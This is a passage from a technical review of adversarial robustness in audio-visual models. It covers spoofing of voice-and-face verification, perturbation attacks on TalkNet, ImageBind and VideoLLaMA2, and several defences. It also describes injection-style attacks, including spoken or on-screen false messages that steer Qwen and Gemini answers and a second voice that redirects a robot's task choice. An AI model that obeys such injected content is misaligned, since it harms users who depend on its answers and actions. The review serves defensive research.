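| Face only | 23.5 and 22.2 | 37.6 and 33.0 | Face |
| Fused | 4.22 and 3.47 | 11.0 and 16.1 | Both |

Fusion lowered the error rate slightly for ordinary impostors. When both voice and face were forged, the fused system did no better than the voice-only system did against a forged voice, and in the second group it did worse. Karam and colleagues did not test the fused system with only one of the two forged, so its performance in that case has to be inferred. If only the voice is forged, the impostor's own face should usually score lower than an animated picture of the victim, so the fused error rate should be below the 11.0% and 16.1% measured when both were forged. The size of the drop depends on how the system weights voice and face. The face verifier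 was so inaccurate that training probably gave most of the weight to the voice, in which case the face would offer little protection.

These equal error rates may also understate the danger. Calculating an equal error rate involves resetting the threshold after the forgeries arrive, which splits the errors between accepted impostors and rejected genuine users. A working system keeps its old threshold, as Korshunov and colleagues did, so most of the errors are false acceptances.

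Korshunov and colleagues never tested a fused system, but their figures allow a rough estimate for newer verifiers. The estimate assumes that the voice and face checks make independent errors and that the rates for single video frames hold for whole clips. A system that requires both checks to pass would accept a tuned voice with the impostor's own face almost never, a swapped face with the impostor's own voice about 0.3% of the time, and both forgeries together about 90% of the time. A system that requires only one check to pass would accept at least 94% of impostors with one good forgery. A system that averages the two scores would fall somewhere between, depending on how badly the impostor's own voice or face scored.

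The strict rule protects only if the impostor can't obtain the second trait some other way. *FakeAVCeleb* (2021), a collection of forged videos, includes real videos of people with cloned versions of their voices. An impostor who submits such a video has forged only the sound, and the victim's real face passes the face check. The system would then need a further test, such as checking whether the lips match the sound or whether the person is really in front of the camera.

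Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same perturbation attack on a single-stream verifier and on one stream of a fused voice-and-face verifier. The table of adversarial methods in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* includes two attacks on speaker recognition, both of which alter sound, and none on voice and face together. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) cites evidence that perturbing one input can fool systems that combine face images with other sensors, but gives no result for voices.

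*Privacy-preserving Robotic-based Multi-factor Authentication Scheme for Secure Automated Delivery System* (Yang, Pasikhani and colleagues, 2024) comes closest in design. Its delivery robot hands over a parcel only if the customer's face, voice and spoken code all match. Before these checks, a transformer reconstructs the face image and the voice spectrogram, using the relationship between them to remove perturbations. An attacker should have to fool both the face and voice verifiers to steal a parcel, but can stop the delivery by spoiling either stream. A perturbed voice could also affect the repaired face, a risk similar to that in V-CAFE's repair of sound from the lips.

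Tests with missing or random input are more encouraging, but they don't involve an attacker. In *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition* (2025), a fused system identified 99.90% of test clips from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews, using both face and voice, 99.28% using the face alone, and 98.51% using the voice alone. *Noise-tolerant Audio-visual Online Person Verification using an Attention-based Neural Network Fusion* (2018) replaced the voice or face embedding with random numbers and found that neural fusion did better than a single embedding.

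Accuracy on clean recordings also doesn't show whether an altered voice or face alone can defeat a system. *Flexibility Has a Price* (2026) tested verification on a small set of videos where the face alone separated every genuine user from every impostor. Adding the voice left the equal error rate at 0%. Many weightings of face and voice would give that result, including some in which a forged voice could determine the outcome.

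### Who is talking?

An attacker can also target an earlier step. *Push-Pull*, the 2022 study of active speaker detection, notes that a verification system may first use such a detector to match the voice to a face. If an attack makes the detector classify a silent face as talking, the system may pair the voice with the wrong person.

The researchers attacked TalkNet, a leading detector at the time. It receives the sound and a series of cropped images of one face, and outputs the probability that this person is speaking in each frame. Separate encoders process the sound and the images. A cross-attention stage then adds information from each stream to the other's features, and a final stage joins the two sets of features and makes the prediction. During training, TalkNet has two extra outputs, one that predicts from the sound features and one from the image features. Only the joint output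 is active in normal use.

TalkNet learned from 29,723 clips of AVA Active Speaker, a collection with labels for who is speaking. Its mean average precision on the 8,015 evaluation clips was 92.58%. For the attacks, the researchers picked 450 clips that it classified correctly, half with the person speaking and half without, so its score started at 100%. A random ranking would score about 50%. Under white-box PGD at the main budget, the scores were:

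| Attack | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sound only | 99% |
| Images only | 77% |
| Both | 65.2% |

Attacking the sound and images together lowered TalkNet's score by 34.8 points, more than the 24-point total of the drops from attacking each separately. So when only the images were attacked, the clean sound probably made up for some of the damage. But the study did not include a sound-only or image-only detector, so we can't tell whether TalkNet did better than either would have.

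The sound attack may have failed for several reasons. The researchers suggest that a clip has far fewer sound samples than pixels. The task also matters, because the sound can reveal that someone is speaking, but the face shows whether it is this person. The attack could also change each sound sample by at most 0.0005, which is half the limit at which attacks on voice-only recognition cut accuracy to nearly zero, and a twentieth of the 0.01 that *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) allows for PGD on voice verification. The limit for images was 0.5, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255, since five volunteers did little better than guessing at telling attacked clips from clean ones (53.33% correct). TalkNet's resistance to the sound attack is therefore weak evidence that sound attacks in general are harmless.

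Perturbations computed on two modified versions of TalkNet barely affected the original. One version had no cross-attention, and the other used a different kind of sound feature.

The researchers also compared two white-box attackers. The "inference-aware" attacker raises the loss of the joint output, the only one used for the final prediction. The "training-aware" attacker raises a weighted sum of the losses of all three outputs, and it did more damage. Both attackers could have chosen the same perturbations, so the inference-aware attacker had failed to find the best ones. The extra outputs probably give the search a more direct route to each stream's features. An attack that targets only the final output may therefore make a fused model seem safer than it is.

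### Pushing and pulling the features

The proposed defence adds four terms to TalkNet's training loss. The first pushes the average features of speech and non-speech apart within each stream. The second pulls the features of each class together within each stream. The third pulls the average sound and image features of the same class together, and the fourth does the same for the sound and image features of each moment. The terms are meant to leave gaps between the classes that are too wide for a small perturbation to cross.

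The researchers tested the defence only against joint attacks. The clean scores below come from the whole evaluation set, but the attack scores come only from clips that every version classified correctly, so some attack scores are higher than the clean ones. The different choice of clips probably also explains why undefended TalkNet scores 47.79% here and 65.2% above.

| Training | Clean | Joint PGD attack |
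|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.58% | 47.79% |
| Best version trained on attacked clips | 92.15% | 60.01% |
| Second term only | 92.05% | 88.93% |
| First and fourth terms | 91.81% | 93.15% |
| First and fourth terms, plus training on attacked clips | 91.70% | 99.97% |

The gains are large and clean performance falls by less than one point, but the effect of combining terms is erratic. The first term alone gives 80.98% under attack and the second alone 88.93%, yet the two together give only 64.11%. The first and third together give 49.27%, hardly better than no defence. Chance differences between training runs could explain this, as could attacks that missed the weaknesses of some versions. The second explanation is worth checking because one score reached 99.97% against an attacker with full access, and the choice of loss had already changed how well the attacks on TalkNet worked. Attacking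 the separated features directly, with larger budgets and then through one stream at a time, would test it.

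## Are self-supervised encoders and omni-modal models harder to attack through one stream?

Tian and Xu's instrument classifier learned from 312 labelled videos. Many newer systems start from a self-supervised encoder, a network that has learned which sounds and images belong together from many unlabelled recordings. Omni-modal models pass the output of pretrained encoders to a large language model, which answers questions about a clip. We might expect a network that has learned both how a dog looks and how it sounds to cope better when an attacker alters only the image or only the sound.

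### Learning by matching and predicting

CAV-MAE, the large event classifier mentioned earlier, begins with self-supervised training of two kinds. The first is matching. The network turns the sound and the images of each clip into embeddings, and learns to give the two embeddings from the same clip a high similarity. Take a batch of clips and scale the sound embedding aᵢ and image embedding vᵢ of each clip i to length 1. The usual matching loss for clip i is

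−log [ exp(aᵢ · vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢ · vⱼ / τ) ],

where the sum runs over every clip in the batch. The product aᵢ · vᵢ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant τ sets how much a small lead counts. At 0.07, a common value, a lead of 0.2 makes the right match about 17 times as probable as any one wrong match.

The loss depends only on differences in similarity, so a true pair has to be more similar than the alternatives but not necessarily very similar, and an attacker can exploit that.

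The second kind of training is prediction. *Contrastive Audio-Visual Masked Autoencoder* (2022), which introduced CAV-MAE, hides 75% of each stream's patches and trains the network to rebuild them from the remaining patches of both streams. The total loss is the rebuilding loss plus a weighted matching loss.

The speech encoder AV-HuBERT also learns by predicting which cluster of similar speech frames each hidden stretch of sound and lip video belongs to. According to *AV2Wav* (2023), training sometimes removes a whole stream, and some versions add noise or a competing voice while still training the network to predict the clusters learned from clean speech.

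These tasks train a network to use one stream to complete the other, but neither loss covers sounds optimised against the network. It is unclear whether the training helps anyway, because single-stream comparisons are missing for both encoders. Published attacks mostly target encoders with a wider shared space.

### Imitating another scene

ImageBind is the best-known of these encoders. It matches sounds, text and other inputs to images, so all of them end up in one embedding space. The sound of barking lands near the word "dog" even though ImageBind never trained on pairs of sound and text. LanguageBind matches the other inputs to text instead. Either encoder can be used to classify an input without further training, by embedding the input and every label and picking the label with the highest similarity.

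Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, used this space to make one thing pass for another. The attacker picks a target text t, and then uses PGD to find the sound perturbation that minimises

1 − cos(E(a + δₐ), T(t)),

where E is the sound encoder and T the text encoder. The attacker doesn't need to know what task the embedding will serve. The table gives results for 100 AudioSet recordings, each with a randomly chosen target label.

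| Sound given to ImageBind | Average similarity to the target label | Classified as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording of the target | 0.11 | 23% |
| Unrelated recording, unaltered | 0.01 | 1% |
| Unrelated recording, budget 0.005 | 0.11 | 13% |
| Unrelated recording, budget 0.01 | 0.28 | 67% |
| Unrelated recording, budget 0.05 | 0.78 | 100% |

At a budget of 0.05, the imitation is seven times as similar to the label as a genuine recording, and the classifier accepts it every time. Changing each pixel of an image by at most one brightness level out of 255 made ImageBind choose the attacker's label 93% of the time.

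ImageBind's sound budgets apply to spectrogram values, which may make the attack unrealistically strong. AudioCLIP, a similar encoder, takes the waveform as input, and a budget of 0.005 was enough for 93% success. *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) presents CrossFire, another attack with the same goal. It first converts the target into the type of input the attacker will alter, for example text into an image, and then matches the embeddings.

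All of these tests use the altered sound or image as the only input, but the similarities allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a clean stream were added. Suppose a system scores each label by adding its similarity to the sound and its similarity to the image. Zhang and colleagues report that a clean image has an average similarity of 0.29 to its own label and 0.09 to an unrelated one. A sound altered with a budget of 0.05 has a similarity of 0.78 to the attacker's label and, we assume, 0.01 to the true one. The attacker's label then scores 0.87 and the true label 0.30.

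At a budget of 0.01, the attacker's label totals 0.37. The true label gets 0.30 if the altered sound no longer resembles it at all, and 0.40 if the sound keeps its usual similarity of 0.11, so the clean image might be just enough to preserve the correct answer. These averages come from different datasets and nobody has run the combined test, but they suggest that shared spaces have a particular weakness. Genuine matches have low similarity because training didn't require more, while forged matches can score almost as high as the scale allows. A system could reject similarities that are too high to be genuine, but the attacker could stop the search before reaching them.

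### Does large-scale training make the encoders sturdier?

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked three unified multi-modal encoders one input at a time. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, three of which use the model's gradients. Attack budgets are in the maximum norm, and figures are percentage accuracies.

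| Encoder | Input | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | Images | 73.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| | Sound | 57.1 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| LanguageBind | Images | 75.4 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| | Video | 71.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| | Sound | 94.7 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| UniBind | Images | 82.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| | Video | 74.3 | 20.3 | 12.5 |
| | Sound | 70.6 | 7.7 | 1.5 |

The images come from ImageNet, the videos from a collection of human actions, and the sounds from ESC-50, which has 50 classes. Guessing would get 2% of the sounds right, so at the larger budget all three encoders do worse on sounds than guessing. In Liao and colleagues' results, accuracy falls by at least as large a share on images as on sounds, although they describe sound as especially vulnerable. Pretraining on millions of examples gave the encoders high clean accuracy but very little resistance to attack.

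Further training can recover some of the loss. *RLBind* (Lu, 2025) fine-tuned LanguageBind on attacked inputs, training it to give the clean and attacked versions of each input the same similarity to every label. At 2/255, accuracy rose from 19% to 41% on attacked sounds and from 9% to 57% on attacked images. At 4/255, the fine-tuned encoder still misclassified more than 80% of attacked sounds.

Liao and colleagues report better figures for their own method, which adds a small trained network after a frozen encoder. One version of UniBind got 48.3% of sounds right at an attack budget of 8/255, but only 40.1% with no attack and 35.4% at 2/255. An attacker can leave the sound alone or use only part of the budget, so accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed clean accuracy or rise with the budget. The test perturbations probably targeted the original encoder and not the added network.

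Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, instead clean the input before ImageBind receives it. A generative model reconstructs the input several times, and the system combines the outcomes. They report that this reduces the success rate of adversarial illusions to nearly zero. This result calls for caution because attackers were able to get around an earlier cleaning method, JPEG compression. It cut the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' altered images on ImageBind from 100% to 5%, but when they accounted for compression while optimising the images, 88% succeeded.

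### How a language model receives sound

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. An omni-modal model turns sound and video into lists of the same length and places them in one sequence with the question. VideoLLaMA2, the main model in *SoundBreak*, does this in four steps:

1. It cuts the sound into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds and measures the energy of each in 128 frequency bands.
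2. A sound encoder called BEATs turns these measurements into features, and a projection layer turns the features into tokens.
3. An image encoder based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, does the same for the video frames.
4. A language model with 28 layers processes the sound tokens, video tokens and question together, and writes the answer.

Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni follow the same plan with a different sound encoder, modelled on Whisper's.

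The language model combines the streams through attention, which is a form of middle fusion. Each layer updates every token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, using weights computed from the tokens themselves. The tokens from a false sound can therefore add false content and also draw weight away from the video.

### One noise for two thousand questions

*SoundBreak* tested how far an attacker could get with a universal perturbation ten seconds long, looped for longer clips. The search began with a recording of ringing bells and improved it step by step, using the model's gradients. The researchers tried six objectives, which aim at different stages of the model:

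- **Answer:** lower the probability of the correct answer.
- **Encoder:** make the sound encoder's output as unlike its output for the clean sound as possible.
- **Video attention:** reduce the attention that the language model pays to video tokens.
- **Sound attention:** increase the attention that it pays to sound tokens.
- **Random attention:** push the pattern of attention towards a random one.
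- **Hidden states:** change the intermediate results in every layer.

A seventh attack adds the six together with equal weight. The table shows the percentage of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers that each attack turned wrong. The researchers optimised all the perturbations on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. In Music-AVQA, the model gives short answers about musical performances. In AVSD, it describes a video, and another language model marks the description as correct or incorrect. The last column compares the clean sound with the perturbation, in decibels.

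| Objective | AVQA | Music-AVQA | AVSD | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10.27 | 10.74 | 50.43 | −11.48 |
| Encoder | 89.12 | 12.92 | 57.03 | −1.77 |
| Video attention | 18.72 | 7.94 | 49.34 | −1.02 |
| Sound attention | 56.21 | 9.81 | 43.85 | 0.33 |
| Random attention | 17.24 | 9.81 | 45.67 | 0.05 |
| Hidden states | 15.13 | 10.28 | 41.53 | 0.56 |
| All six | 96.03 | 13.80 | 59.48 | −6.23 |

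On AVQA, the combined attack, which targets every stage at once, cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9% without changing any pixels. The encoder attack alone, which corrupts the sound tokens before they reach the language model, cut it to 11.0% without using the answers, the video or the language model.

Attention measurements suggest that the false sound takes over because the language model gives it much more weight, even though it still uses the video. Under the combined attack, the average score for attention to sound tokens rose from 9.0 to 29.2, while the score for video tokens fell only from 15.5 to 13.3. Early layers mattered most. Raising attention to sound in the first ten layers alone made 39.75% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 2.04% for the last ten.

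### Worse than guessing

VideoLLaMA2 answered 3.9% of the AVQA questions correctly. If each question has four options, guessing without the clip would get about 25% right, so VideoLLaMA2 fails the untouched-stream comparison even without a measurement of its accuracy on silent video.

Neither losing the sound nor a simple push towards one wrong option can explain a score that low. The same perturbation went into every clip, so it carried no information about which option was right. If it had made the model always choose the first option, for example, the model would still have been right about a quarter of the time, unless the first option is rarely correct. To do much worse, the model must either use the clip to avoid the right option, which would be strange, or write something that matches none of the options. A model that hears bells in every clip might do the latter. *SoundBreak* doesn't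 break down the wrong answers, so we can't tell which happened. The difference matters in practice because a system could easily catch an answer that isn't on the list. The model's confidence would give less warning, since it averaged 0.85 when the attack succeeded, compared with 0.93 on the clean versions.

### How loud, and compared with what?

Anyone listening would hear the perturbations from the two strongest attacks in *SoundBreak*, although the paper describes its successful attacks as having low distortion. The perturbation had about four times the energy of the original sound in the combined attack (a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 dB) and about one and a half times in the encoder attack. The budgets were between 0.3 and 1.0 on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, and even the smallest lets the perturbation come within about 10 decibels of the loudest possible sound.

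The other evidence for low distortion is LPIPS, a score that compares images using a neural network. The researchers applied it to spectrogram images and ran no listening test. Their abstract cites an LPIPS of at most 0.08 and a positive signal-to-noise ratio as signs of a subtle attack. The most successful attack that meets both conditions targets sound attention and has a success rate of 56.21%.

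Since the perturbations are so loud, we need to know how much damage any equally loud sound would do. *SoundBreak* includes no test with silence, random noise of the same energy or the original bell recording. Two of its results partly make up for this by showing that loudness alone doesn't explain the 96%. The loudest perturbation, from the answer objective, had 14 times the energy of the clean sound but turned only 10.27% of the correct answers wrong. An encoder attack optimised on Music-AVQA turned only 2.30% wrong on AVQA.

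When the loudest perturbation heavily masked the original sound, VideoLLaMA2 still answered 85.0% of the AVQA questions correctly. Some of the sound may have come through, but the clean images probably held enough evidence to answer most of these questions. If so, the combined attack overrode answers that the model could have given from the images alone.

### The low scores are not signs of strength

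The encoder attack turned 89.07% of the correct answers wrong on Music-AVQA when the researchers optimised it on that dataset. The combined attack turned only 13.80% wrong there, but they had optimised its perturbation for AVQA, so the low figure is weak evidence that musical questions are safer.

Part of the 13.80% attack success rate may not be damage, because the rate counts right answers that become wrong and ignores wrong answers that become right. Turning 13.80% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers on Music-AVQA wrong should have lowered accuracy by about 11 points, but it fell by only 5.7, from 80.7% to 75.0%. The attack must also have turned roughly half as many wrong answers right, as any disturbance might. The AVSD success rates, which are between 41% and 60% for all seven attacks, may also overstate the damage. Without a control, we don't know how many descriptions the judge would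 have marked differently after a harmless change to the sound.

For the two Qwen models, *SoundBreak* reports white-box success only for the answer objective. Attacks with this objective turned 5.10% of correct answers wrong on Qwen 2.5 Omni and 4.40% on Qwen 3 Omni. The figure for VideoLLaMA2 in the same comparison was 10.27%, but this reflects a poor search, since later runs with more training clips and steps reached 93.15% with the same objective.

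| Training clips | Optimisation steps | Correct answers turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 121,000 | 36.76% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87.00% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10.27% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2.16% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 78.82% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93.15% |

The run with 2,000 clips did far worse than shorter runs on both smaller and larger sets, so chance plays a large part. The researchers also note that success is sensitive to the starting point. Nobody has reported equally long searches on the Qwen models. The encoder attack worked well on VideoLLaMA2 but barely changed the output of Qwen 3 Omni's sound encoder. The similarity between that encoder's outputs for clean and attacked sound stayed at 0.93, compared with 0.50 for VideoLLaMA2. The encoder may be sturdier, or this may be another failed search, and *SoundBreak* doesn't report how many answers changed.

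Two of the weaker results can't be right as reported. The attack on video attention reportedly turned 18.72% of the correct AVQA answers wrong, which would leave accuracy at about 82% at best, but the paper's accuracy table lists 92.0%. The figures for random attention conflict in the same way. For the encoder attack and the combined attack, the success rates and accuracies are consistent.

### Plain messages and newer models

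Qwen 3 Omni barely reacted to *SoundBreak*'s optimised noise, but it often followed the plain messages used by Chen and Ghadiyaram. With a false answer spoken over WorldSense clips, the model gave that answer 61.39% of the time, up from 14.35% without the message, and its accuracy fell from 55.7% to 24.9%.

This study has the controls that *SoundBreak* lacks. On WorldSense, random noise and random speech changed the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 Omni and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by less than one point. The content of the message caused the larger drops. Qwen 2.5 Omni's accuracy fell by 6 points when the spoken message was "The answer is B", by 29 when it was the text of the wrong option, and by 38 when it was a short phrase that another language model had written to be persuasive.

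Chen and Ghadiyaram attacked only the images, using on-screen messages, and their tests included models released in 2026. The table shows the percentage of the time that four models gave the attacker's answer. The MMA-Bench questions are about which object is visible, and the false message names a different object.

| Model | MMA-Bench, false speech | MMA-Bench, false text | WorldSense, no attack | WorldSense, false speech | WorldSense, false text |
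|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 24.27 | 50.34 | 17.67 | 60.57 | 73.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.43 | 5.80 | 14.58 | 48.33 | 49.82 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.76 | 2.60 | 9.53 | 43.41 | 56.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.15 | 1.53 | 10.03 | 32.18 | 41.01 |

The MMA-Bench results for false speech are the best evidence so far that a clean stream can protect a model. When a voice named the wrong object but the images were intact, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell only from 97.11% to 96.96%. Clean sound protected it nearly as well. When the screen showed false text and the question was about what was audible, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.1 points, although Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 12.2.

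On WorldSense, the same models were much easier to mislead. This may be partly because the message there states an answer to the question instead of just naming an object. The questions are also harder, which may matter too. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 67% of them right without an attack, so the clean stream often supplies only weak evidence for the correct answer, and a false message can change the model's answer more easily. Better models may therefore resist one-stream attacks on easy questions well before they resist them on hard ones.

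False speech can also compete with true speech in the same stream. Chen and Ghadiyaram gave Qwen 2.5 Omni two camera images and a spoken instruction for a robot, and asked it to choose among ten tasks. It chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials. When a second voice named a different task, the model chose that task in 50 trials. When matching text also appeared in one camera image, it did so in 140. An unrelated sentence, "The lights are on", changed nothing. The clean images could not show which instruction was the user's, because they showed only the scene.

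A model that has learned to disregard stray captions may still fail when an adversarial perturbation changes the pixels invisibly. Research on these perturbations has concentrated on models that take images and text, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found fewer attacks on models that take video or sound. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* lists two attacks on video models, FMM-Attack and I2V-MLLM. FMM-Attack targets Video-ChatGPT, which doesn't receive the soundtrack, so its results can't show whether clean sound would have helped.

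*SoundBreak*'s encoder attack would be easy to adapt to target images instead of sound. VideoLLaMA2 processes its frames with an encoder based on CLIP, and Zhang and colleagues fooled encoders of that family every time with pixel changes of at most 16 brightness levels. An experimenter could optimise the frames against the image encoder, leave the sound clean, and compare the answers with those for black frames and for frames altered by random noise of the same strength. Questions about the sound would be the most informative, because the model could answer them without using the frames.

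## Which defences protect fused classifiers, and at what cost?

A defence for a fused classifier has to detect an attack and identify which stream was attacked. The lip-sync detector described earlier can raise an alarm, but it doesn't show whether the sound or the video is false. Any classifier with only two streams has the same problem.

### Why two streams can't settle a disagreement

Suppose a classifier's sound features suggest "siren" and its image features suggest "dog". An attacker has altered either the sound of a dog clip or the images of a siren clip. If both attacks can produce the same pair of features, no rule for combining the features can classify both clips correctly. Similarly, no rule for combining a face score and a voice score could stop every attack on person recognition.

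A third stream can solve this by breaking the tie. The false features may also differ from those of any real siren, in which case a system can reject them without comparing the streams. Or the designer can make the encoders robust enough that a small perturbation never produces a convincing "siren".

Yang, Lin and colleagues measured how much a third input helps even without a special defence. They trained action classifiers on several frames of a clip, treated each frame as a separate input, and attacked only one frame. When the classifier processed the frames separately and averaged the outputs, its accuracy under attack was 46.9% with two frames, 62.0% with three and 67.0% with five. Without an attack, its accuracy stayed between 72.4% and 74.0%. The third frame helps most because two clean frames can then outweigh the attacked one. This is close to the best case for redundancy, because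 frames from one clip are nearly identical, while sound and images have much less in common.

### Finding the odd one out

The same researchers built a defence around the third stream. Their cooking classifier, which receives frames, motion and sound, keeps the encoders it learned from clean clips. A small "odd-one-out" network takes the three lists of features and outputs four probabilities. Three of them are the probabilities that the frames, the motion or the sound is false, and the fourth is the probability that nothing is. Four small fusion networks then combine the features. Each of the first three leaves out one stream, and the last uses everything. The result is a weighted sum,

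z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + o₃e₃ + o₄e₄,

where eᵢ is the output of a fusion network and oᵢ is the matching probability. If the odd-one-out network is certain that the sound is false, all the weight goes to the fusion network that leaves the sound out.

For each training clip, the algorithm computes a PGD perturbation for each stream in turn, against the complete defended model. It trains the odd-one-out network to identify the altered stream, and the fusion networks to classify the clip correctly despite the perturbation. The table shows the percentage of EPIC-Kitchens actions that each classifier identified correctly. The two other defences are earlier fusion methods designed for ordinary corruption, which the researchers retrained on adversarial perturbations.

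| Classifier | Clean | Frames attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer | 30.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Gated fusion | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Trained without the attacked stream | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

Odd-one-out fusion recovers most of the lost accuracy and doesn't reduce accuracy on clean clips. Under the sound attack, it is still 3.5 points worse than a classifier built without sound, though that classifier has an unfair advantage because its designers knew which stream to leave out. In the paper's tests on film reviews and on object detection for driving, the defence also did worse than dropping the attacked stream, except that it detected cyclists half a point better when the laser depth map was attacked.

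Mistakes by the odd-one-out network account for nearly all of the shortfall. It correctly identified the altered stream in 84.7% of sound attacks. If the classifier matched the soundless one's 25.6% accuracy whenever the network was right and failed whenever it was wrong, it would score 21.7% (84.7% of 25.6%), compared with the measured 22.1%. The same calculation gives 16.1% for the attack on the frames, compared with the measured 16.8%.

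On clean clips, the network was right only 66.8% of the time and raised false alarms on the rest. These do little harm because a classifier that drops one good stream still has two others. With only two streams, every false alarm would leave the classifier with one.

Comparing the streams' predictions worked worse than comparing their features. It identified 52.8% of sound attacks and left accuracy at 13.8%. One likely reason is that each stream is a poor classifier on its own here. Sound alone classifies 12.1% of actions correctly, frames alone 18.7%, and motion alone 19.0%, so their predictions often disagree even without an attack.

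### How hard did the attackers try?

Yang, Lin and colleagues' main attack was adaptive, since it used the gradients of the whole defended model. They also tried perturbations computed on a sound-only classifier, without using the fused model. Against these, gated fusion scored 26.3%, Kim and Ghosh's layer 23.9% and odd-one-out fusion 27.1%. All three seem almost immune in this test, which would not on its own reveal that the first two defences drop to 7.0% and 8.0% under an adaptive attack.

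The adaptive attack may still make odd-one-out fusion look more robust than it is. The attack ran for ten steps and tried to raise the classification loss. Once the odd-one-out network gives a weight of 0.99 to the fusion network that excludes sound, the other three share a weight of 0.01, and the gradient reaching the sound through them is about a hundred times weaker than it would be at full weight. An attacker could avoid this by adding a loss term that pushes the odd-one-out network to label every stream clean or, better still, to label a clean stream as the attacked one.

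Yang, Lin and colleagues didn't report an attack of that kind. They attacked the sound features directly, which left accuracy at 23.5%, and tried to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen action, which left it at 27.7%. The clean scores differ between these tests, which suggests that they trained a separate version of the defence against each attack. If so, the results don't show how well one trained version works against an attack it wasn't trained on.

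The defence saves less computation than it seems to. In the object detector, it trains 6.8 million parameters and keeps 201.1 million fixed, but in the cooking classifier, it trains 57.9 million and keeps only 30.8 million fixed. Training also has to compute the perturbations through the fixed encoders. With three streams and ten PGD steps per stream, this adds about thirty forward and backward passes for every training clip.

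In an ordinary video, the motion stream comes from the frames, so an attacker who alters the pixels usually alters the motion too. Yang, Lin and colleagues attacked images and motion separately. If an attacker changed both together, the two false visual streams could match each other and override the clean sound. For a video with a soundtrack, this defence is therefore better suited to false sound than to false images.

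### Pushing sound and image features apart

Tian and Xu designed a defence for exactly two streams. Its first part is an extra term in the training loss, the cosine similarity of the sound features fₐ and the image features fᵥ:

loss = classification loss + (fₐ · fᵥ) / (‖fₐ‖ ‖fᵥ‖).

Neither encoder outputs negative values, so the extra term lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 0 when no feature is active in both lists. Training therefore pushes the two streams to use different features, while the classification loss keeps both useful. Tian and Xu expected this to give tighter clusters for each class within each stream, so that an attacker would have to shift the features further to change the prediction. Pulling the two lists together seems just as reasonable, since both describe the same event, so they tested that too.

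The second part is a memory bank of features from clean training clips. When a new clip arrives, the system looks for a mixture of stored features that resembles the clip's own features f:

minimise ‖f − Mα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, then use f* = Mα.

The columns of M are the stored features, and α sets how much of each to use. The λ term keeps most entries of α at zero, so f* is a blend of a few clean examples. Anything in f that no clean example contains should disappear. The researchers averaged f* with the original features because that worked better, so half of whatever the bank removes remains in the result.

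These are accuracies on MIT-MUSIC, in per cent, under FGSM with a budget of 0.06.

| Version | Clean | Sound attacked | Image attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Features pulled together | 89.42 | 52.88 | 45.19 | 31.73 |
| Features pushed apart | 91.35 | 70.19 | 46.15 | 36.54 |
| Memory bank alone | 89.42 | 53.85 | 50.00 | 20.19 |
| Pushed apart, with memory bank | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |

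Pushing the features apart accounts for most of the improvement when the sound is attacked, and the bank contributes more when the image is attacked. The defence doesn't reduce accuracy on clean clips. But under attack, it is less accurate than a classifier that uses only the unattacked stream. Under the sound attack, an image-only classifier gets 85 of the 104 clips right (81.73%) and the full defence gets 76. Under the image attack, a sound-only classifier gets 62 right and the full defence gets 56. The gap is smallest on AVE under the image attack, where the full defence gets 118 of 402 clips right and the sound-only classifier gets 120.

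The full defence is less effective against the stronger momentum attack. On MIT-MUSIC, it scores 64.42% with the sound attacked and 27.88% with the image attacked, well above the undefended 20.19% and 16.35% but well below the untouched streams. The coin toss described earlier picks the sound-only or image-only classifier at random. The defence does better than this on all three datasets when the sound is attacked (64% against 41% on MIT-MUSIC, for example), but worse on all three when the image is attacked, by three to eight points.

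The extra loss term changes only the training, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished network already tests it. The memory bank, however, adds a step between the encoders and the decision. Tian and Xu solved that step with a differentiable method, so an attacker could send gradients through it, but they describe no attack designed to defeat the bank. Such an attack could make a flute's features resemble a blend of stored cello features. The bank would then rebuild a cello, because it can remove what looks unlike any clean clip but can't detect convincing features that belong to the wrong clip.

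### Looking robust by ignoring a stream

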